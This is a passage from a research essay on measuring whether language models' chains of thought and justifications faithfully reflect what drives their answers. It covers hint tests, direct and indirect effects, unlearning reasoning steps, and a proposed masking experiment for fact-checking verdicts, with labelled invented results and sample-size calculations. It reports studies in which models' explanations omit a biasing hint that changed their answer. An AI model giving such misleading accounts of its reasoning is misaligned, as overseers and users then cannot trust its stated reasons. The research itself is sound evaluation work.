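Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for other kinds of hint, whereas the curves for two less conspicuous kinds stayed nearly flat in the small models. But those curves could also be nearly flat if the chance of a random mention was close to zero. If each chain had a 0.1% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains would be only about 1.6%.

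Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. Let x be the prompt, h the hint, c the chain written without the hint, and c_h the chain written with it. P is the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = average of [P(x with h, c) − P(x, c)]

indirect effect = average of [P(x, c_h) − P(x, c)]

The direct effect is the change in an answer's probability from adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the old chain. The indirect effect is the change from replacing the old chain with the one the hint produced, while leaving the hint out of the prompt. In the library case, the old chain c is J2 and the hinted chain c_h is J1. Suppose that without the editor's remark, the model assigns True a probability of 0.10 after J2 and 0.70 after J1, and that with the remark, it assigns 0.20 after J2. The direct effect is then 0.10 and the indirect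 effect is 0.60. Most of the remark's influence passes through J1, although J1 doesn't mention the editor.

Zaman and Srivastava calculated both effects using only chains that didn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was a machine-readable tag containing the answer, and the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the hinted option. In the larger model Qwen3-32B, the chains written with the tag made the hinted answer less likely.

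*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives an example of the opposite extreme, in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the chain stays nearly the same. The paper treats this as a shortcut from prompt to answer, and requires the prompt's influence to pass through the chain.

An indirect effect doesn't prove that the reasoning carries the hint's influence. Zaman and Srivastava found internal traces of the hint at places where the chains stated their answers. Some of the effect may therefore pass through a sentence such as "the answer is C", the kind of cue that masking is meant to remove. The model they used to detect mentions of the hint was also weak, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. However, their conclusions didn't change when they repeated the ellipsis test on chains that contained none of the hint's words.

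Barez and colleagues reply in the 2026 version of their paper that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but that any notable amount is still dangerous. They call an explanation that hides a biasing hint "actively misleading" because it misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

The two positions are less opposed than they seem. The indirect effect is good evidence that a chain can affect the answer without mentioning the hint, so leaving out the hint doesn't show that the chain had no effect. But this is little help to someone deciding whether to trust J1. Every justification leaves out some causes, and an omission is serious if knowing the missing cause would change the reader's mind. The editor's opinion is such a cause, because it isn't evidence about the library, and a reader who knew it had influenced the verdict would discount the verdict.

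### Text in the context and knowledge in the weights

Masking removes words from the context (the text the model reads while it answers) but doesn't change the weights (the numbers that store what the model learned in training). If the date of Barrett's confirmation is masked in the justification, the date may still be stored in the weights. The model's verdict would then stay the same even if it relied on that date.

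Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore edited the weights. They call a chain contextually faithful if the answer depends on the written text, and parametrically faithful if the text matches knowledge in the weights that the model uses to answer. To test the latter, they split a chain into sentences and trained a copy of the model to make one sentence less likely, targeting only content words such as nouns, verbs and numbers. The altered model then answered the question without writing or reading a chain. They repeated this for every sentence and scored the chain as follows:

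score = 1 if unlearning at least one sentence changes the answer, and 0 otherwise

The training lowered the probability of the target sentence by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and the questions. Because it could also damage the model in general, they checked for side effects. About 95% or more of the answers to 20 unrelated questions stayed the same, and accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

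They compared the results with a context test, the inserted-error test of Lanham and colleagues. These are the shares of questions on which each edit changed the answer:

| Model | Science questions, unlearning | Science questions, inserted mistake | StrategyQA, unlearning | StrategyQA, inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 44% | 18% | 31% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69% | 46% | 71% | 48% |
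| Mistral-7B | 60% | 36% | 48% | 30% |
| Phi-3-mini | 46% | 38% | 22% | 50% |

Across all four sets of questions, unlearning changed more answers in 12 of the 16 comparisons. A context test can therefore miss cases where the model uses knowledge that appears in the chain. Zaman and Srivastava ran the unlearning test on chains that did not mention a hint. For Llama-3.2-3B, in at least half of the chains they could test, removing at least one of the sentences from the weights changed the answer.

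Tutek and colleagues used only questions that a model answered the same way with and without a chain, so their figures don't cover cases where writing the chain changed the answer. They regard the share of changed answers as a lower bound on faithfulness, because the unlearning may fail or the model may have a second way to reach the same answer. But the share could also overstate faithfulness, because some of the unlearned sentences state the answer outright. Making "the claim is false" less likely could reduce the probability of False without affecting any reason for it.

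Participants often didn't find the steps that mattered most to be convincing. Their ratings of how well each step supported an answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning that step.

Unlearning can't replace masking in fact-checking. The reopening of the Marlow Falls library appears in the prompt and was never in the model's training data, so there is no stored fact to erase. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, add that unlearning tests only the knowledge stated in a chain of thought. It would miss the editor's remark, as a reader of J1 would, because J1 doesn't mention it.

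Sun and colleagues also trained models to score better on one measure of faithfulness and checked whether the others improved. Training for the unlearning test usually raised scores on context tests. Training for one context test was less reliable, improving the other context tests in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. A good score under one way of editing the text is therefore weak evidence of a good score under another, and even weaker evidence of faithfulness in general.

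### What a positive masking result supports

A positive result shows that text supplied by the experimenter can change the verdict, so a bad justification can mislead the model. It doesn't show that the model's own justification normally changes the verdict, which may be settled before the justification can affect it. It also doesn't show that the justification is complete, because the test keeps the rest of the prompt fixed and so can't detect whether a hint there influenced the verdict.

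It also leaves open whether the model uses the logic that the justification expresses. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, offer a way to separate dependence on the text from dependence on its stated logic. For each answer Y, they identify a minimal set of earlier steps, S, from which the answer follows. The other steps are R, and q is the question. They then divide the information that the steps give about the answer:

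I(Y; S and R | q) = I(Y; S | q) + I(Y; R | q, S)

The first term on the right is dependence that the stated logic accounts for. The second is dependence on text that the argument doesn't need, and Liu and colleagues count this dependence as unfaithful.

J2's argument requires the reopening after repairs and the principle that a shutdown for repairs is not a closure, but not the detail that the repairs took ten weeks. If changing "ten weeks" to "six weeks" flipped the verdict, the verdict would depend on J2 but not on its argument. A masking test that compared J1 with J2 could give the same positive result whether the verdict depended on the argument or only on that detail.

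Liu and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems and multi-step questions, answers with more of this unexplained dependence were consistently less certain. The link with correctness was weak or inconsistent, so a correct verdict does not guarantee that the model followed the argument. Even a second term of zero would not show that it did. A model could respond to the word "reopened" in a sentence that the argument needs without drawing the inference, much as shuffled chains of thought can still help a model answer.

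## Which comparisons would isolate the effect of the reasoning?

In the published masking test, the human-written texts always argued for the correct verdict, while LLaDA's texts often argued for the wrong one. A fairer test would give the model two opposing justifications for the same claim, edit both in the same ways, and measure how far apart its verdicts are after each edit. The proposed design below combines controls from several studies.

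### Two justifications for every claim

Each claim needs one justification that argues for True (J1) and one that argues for False (J2). Similarly, one of Hase and colleagues' systems for multiple-choice questions generated a separate explanation for each possible answer, then scored each answer alongside its explanation.

Forcing a verdict doesn't guarantee that the text will argue for it, as LLaDA's justifications showed. Two people who don't know the intended verdict should read each text with its verdict words blanked out, say which verdict it supports, and underline the reason. If they disagree or find no reason, the researcher rewrites the text. Each text should include only facts from the evidence, so that a false detail, such as a wrong date, can't decide the result.

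The two texts should also match in length and in the number of verdict words, so that masking leaves similar gaps. In the Marlow Falls library example, J1 has 31 words and J2 has 35. Adding "for roof repairs" after the date in J1 brings it to 34 words, and both texts then mention the repairs.

### Six conditions

The model gives its verdict under six conditions, and the prompt always includes the claim and the evidence. The table shows how each condition changes J2, and J1 gets the same edits.

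| Condition | What the model reads | What the comparison tells |
|---|---|---|
| No justification | An empty field | Where the verdict stands on the claim and evidence alone |
| Full text | The claim is false. City records show that the library reopened … so the evidence refutes the claim. | How much the choice of text matters in total |
| Verdict words blanked | The claim is █████. City records show that the library reopened … so the evidence █████ the claim. | How much it matters once the labels are gone |
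| Other words blanked | The claim is false. City █████ show that the library reopened … so the █████ refutes the claim. | Whether gaps alone would weaken the effect as much |
| Verdict words alone | The claim is false. The evidence refutes the claim. | How far labels move the verdict without reasons |
| Verdict words swapped | The claim is true. City records show that the library reopened … so the evidence supports the claim. | Whether labels or reasons win when they conflict |

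This takes 11 verdicts per claim, one without a justification and one for each of the two texts in the other five conditions. For 625 claims, that is 6,875 single-word predictions. The condition with other words blanked needs more, since the researcher should average over several random sets of words.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), researchers used a comparable control inside the network. They replaced a model's internal activations at the place where it stated an intermediate result, and separately inserted the same activations at a random place. They also replaced activations after the model had given its answer. This can't change the answer, so any apparent effect would reveal a mistake in the procedure. Researchers can run the same check on a left-to-right model by placing the justification after the verdict.

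The swapped condition also has a precedent, which shows why it isn't enough by itself. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), researchers studied a model that writes out its reasoning before making navigation decisions. When they reversed the direction the reasoning recommended but kept the reasoning plausible, the model's decisions became much worse. They concluded that the model was following the conclusion of its reasoning, not merely copying words such as "right". But a model that only copied those words would have failed in the same way, because the researchers had reversed them. Testing the model with the direction words blanked out, and again with only those words shown, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

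### The main quantity

For each claim, the main quantity is the change in the probability of True when the researcher exchanges one masked text for the other:

D(masked) = P(V = True | C, E, masked J1) − P(V = True | C, E, masked J2)

The researcher averages this separately over the supported claims and the refuted claims. The mean of the two averages can serve as a headline figure that weights both classes equally. Keeping the classes apart also matters because the misleading text is J2 for a supported claim and J1 for a refuted one.

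A general leaning towards False lowers both probabilities, so taking their difference removes much of its effect. The difference also helps to separate following a text from being disrupted by it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* counts a model as following an altered step only if its new answer is the one that the step implies, and treats any other new answer as disruption. With only two verdicts, any new answer is the one that the misleading text implies, so a single text can't separate following from disruption. With a pair of texts, disruption that pushes both verdicts towards False leaves little difference between them.

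A strong leaning can still hide dependence by pushing both probabilities close to zero, where the same change in the odds produces a much smaller D. Also reporting the change in log-odds would reveal that dependence.

### Reading an invented set of results

The numbers below are invented. The second and third columns give Model A's average probability of True after J1 and after J2. The last two columns give the difference between J1 and J2, averaged over the two classes, for Model A and another model, Model B.

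| Condition | Model A, supported claims (J1 / J2) | Model A, refuted claims (J1 / J2) | Model A, difference | Model B, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 0.78 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Full text | 0.93 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Verdict words blanked | 0.86 / 0.52 | 0.36 / 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Other words blanked | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.52 / 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Verdict words alone | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.29 / 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
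| Verdict words swapped | 0.73 / 0.61 | 0.24 / 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.50 |

Model A's answers depend on more than the verdict words in the justifications. With those words blanked, swapping the justifications still changes the probability of True by 0.34 on supported claims and 0.28 on refuted ones, an average of 0.31. The average is 0.54 with nothing blanked and 0.50 with other words blanked, so gaps alone don't explain the fall to 0.31. The verdict words by themselves produce a difference of 0.22. When they contradict the reasons, the difference remains positive, so the reasons have slightly more influence than the verdict words.

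Comparing these verdicts with the ones given without a justification shows which text had the larger effect. On supported claims, the masked J1 raises the probability of True by 0.08 and the masked J2 lowers it by 0.26. On refuted claims, the masked J2 lowers it by 0.06 and the masked J1 raises it by 0.22. So the misleading texts shift Model A's probability of True at least three times as much as the sound ones, partly because a verdict that is already nearly right has little room to improve.

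Model B's results count against dependence on reasoning and suggest that it copies the labels. With full texts, it looks slightly more responsive than Model A, but its response almost disappears when the verdict words are blanked out. The verdict words alone reproduce nearly all of that response. Swapping them reverses it, so a text that argues for False but carries the label "true" leads the model to answer True.

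A third pattern could easily be mistaken for dependence. Suppose that on supported claims, a model gives True a probability of 0.80 without a justification, 0.22 after the masked J1, which argues for the correct verdict, and 0.20 after the masked J2, which argues for the wrong one. Researchers who tested only J2 might attribute the drop in accuracy to its misleading argument. But J1 lowers the probability almost as much, so the cause must be something the two masked texts share. If masking words other than the verdict has the same effect, the gaps are probably the cause.

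### How many claims does the experiment need?

Every claim goes through every condition, so the researcher can compare verdicts claim by claim. The usual method for yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for comparing classifiers on paired data. The test ignores claims on which the two conditions give the same verdict. If the choice of text makes no difference, the remaining claims should split about evenly between the two directions of disagreement.

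Suppose the model judges 625 claims after each masked text and gives different verdicts on 125 of them. It answers True only after J1 on 78 claims and True only after J2 on 47. The share of True verdicts therefore differs by 31 ÷ 625, or about 5 percentage points. The test statistic is:

(78 − 47)² ÷ (78 + 47) = 7.7

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time.

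The test should compare the verdicts themselves rather than their accuracy. J1 tends to raise accuracy on supported claims and lower it on refuted ones, so the two effects could cancel out in a set that contains both.

To compare two conditions, such as blanking verdict words and blanking other words, the researcher can record for each claim whether replacing J1 with J2 changed the verdict from True to False under each condition. McNemar's test then uses the claims whose verdict changed this way in only one condition.

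For example, Yeom and colleagues compared delaying LLaDA-8B's answer with delaying a reasoning token on 640 questions. Only 34 questions had a correct answer under one delay and a wrong one under the other. The answer delay was right on 25 of them and the reasoning delay on 9, which gives an exact p-value of 0.009. The difference in accuracy was only 2.5 points, half of what they had designed the study to detect, but it was detectable because the two conditions disagreed on so few questions.

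The sample size therefore depends on how often the verdicts disagree as well as on the size of the difference. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that reduces to this for two verdicts:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) ÷ δ²

Here d is the share of claims on which the two verdicts disagree, and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of size δ four times out of five. With d = 0.20 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 620 claims. A slightly stricter version, which sets the significance threshold using the variance expected if there were no difference, gives about 625.

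The AVeriTeC development set has about 427 usable claims, enough to detect a difference of roughly 6 points. At the same rate of disagreement, the 305 refuted claims alone would be enough to detect a difference of about 7 points, and the 122 supported claims a difference of about 11. Detecting a 5-point difference in each class would take about 625 claims of each kind, so the researcher would need claims from outside the development set.

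An effect as large as Model A's would be obvious in a few dozen claims. The larger sample is needed to detect smaller differences between conditions and to make a result near zero informative. With 625 claims and 20% disagreement between conditions, an observed difference of zero would have a 95% interval of about 3.5 points either way. With 50 claims, the interval would be about 12 points either way, so finding no significant difference would be only weak evidence that the effect is small.

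Kotawala warns about a common mistake with sample-size calculators. Many assume two independent groups, and a user may try to correct for pairing by multiplying the result by one minus the correlation. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, this correction gives 515 items with three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala compared. The correct number is 1,028.

A researcher who tests five comparisons and divides the 5% significance level equally among them needs about 920 claims instead of about 620. Claims about the same event may also produce related errors, which would increase the number needed further. Kotawala found that one benchmark was too small for 4 of 9 comparisons between neighboring models when every question counted as independent, and for 6 of 9 after grouping the questions by subject. AVeriTeC has several claims about the 2020 US election, so a researcher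 using it should group claims by event.

McNemar's test uses only labels, while D uses probabilities. To get an interval for D, the researcher can draw claims at random with replacement, recalculate the average, and repeat this thousands of times. Yeom and colleagues did this 10,000 times for differences in accuracy, keeping all the results for a question together. Using probabilities can also reduce the number of claims needed. If D has a standard deviation of 0.30 across claims, detecting an average of 0.05 takes about 280 claims.

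### What to report

Readers need enough detail to repeat the masking and to see where any effect comes from:

- The report should include the complete word list and the matching rule: whether the program matches whole words, parts of words or tokens, and whether it distinguishes capitals.
- It should give the share of words masked and the number and length of the gaps, separately for J1 and J2. If masking removes 12% of one text and 5% of the other, the damage differs as well as the argument.
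- Both probabilities and labels belong in the results, since counts of changed labels miss small shifts.
- All results should appear separately for supported and refuted claims, with the number of claims in each group, so that readers can calculate their own baselines.
- The researcher should also state how many texts failed the check of what they argued and how many needed rewriting.

The researcher should then repeat the six conditions on justifications that the model wrote without a forced verdict, writing a matched text for the opposite verdict in each case. This shows whether the model responds to these justifications as it does to those written for the experiment.

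It still tests the effect of substituting a text, and removing the text can give a very different result. When Cox and colleagues replaced chains of thought with an ellipsis, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 model-task pairs. When they supplied incorrect reasoning instead, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronisms task, although written reasoning improved accuracy least on that task. The researcher should therefore also compare the verdict after the model's own justification with the verdict without any justification, and report that result beside D.

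### Ambiguities that would remain

A large D after masking shows that something other than the listed words affects the verdict. This could be the argument, but it could also be a leftover cue such as "hoax" or a few suggestive words. Adding a condition that shuffles the unmasked words, as Wang and Wei did with chains of thought, would show how much the verdict depends on word order, though scrambled text is also harder to read.

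The two texts will never be equally good, because one has to argue against the evidence. A writer can match their length, but the argument that the library closed for good will still be weaker than the one that it reopened. D therefore reflects both the direction of the argument and its plausibility. To separate them, the researcher could add a second text for each verdict that keeps the same conclusion but gives a reason that doesn't support it. A model that follows arguments should respond less to the poor reason.

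D may also be small on a well-known claim because the model had memorized the answer, even if its verdicts on other claims depend on their justifications. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* avoids this problem by using facts about invented entities. A fact-checking study could include some invented claims and records, like those about Marlow Falls, although they might be easier to judge than real evidence.

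Finally, a justification may work by drawing attention to part of the evidence. When J2 mentions the reopening on 1 June, the model may give more weight to the same date in the city's record and base its verdict on that. The verdict then depends on J2, but only because J2 directs attention to the record, not because of its argument. Removing the record from the prompt would prevent this, but the model would then have to accept J2's date without verifying it, which is a different task from checking a claim against evidence.
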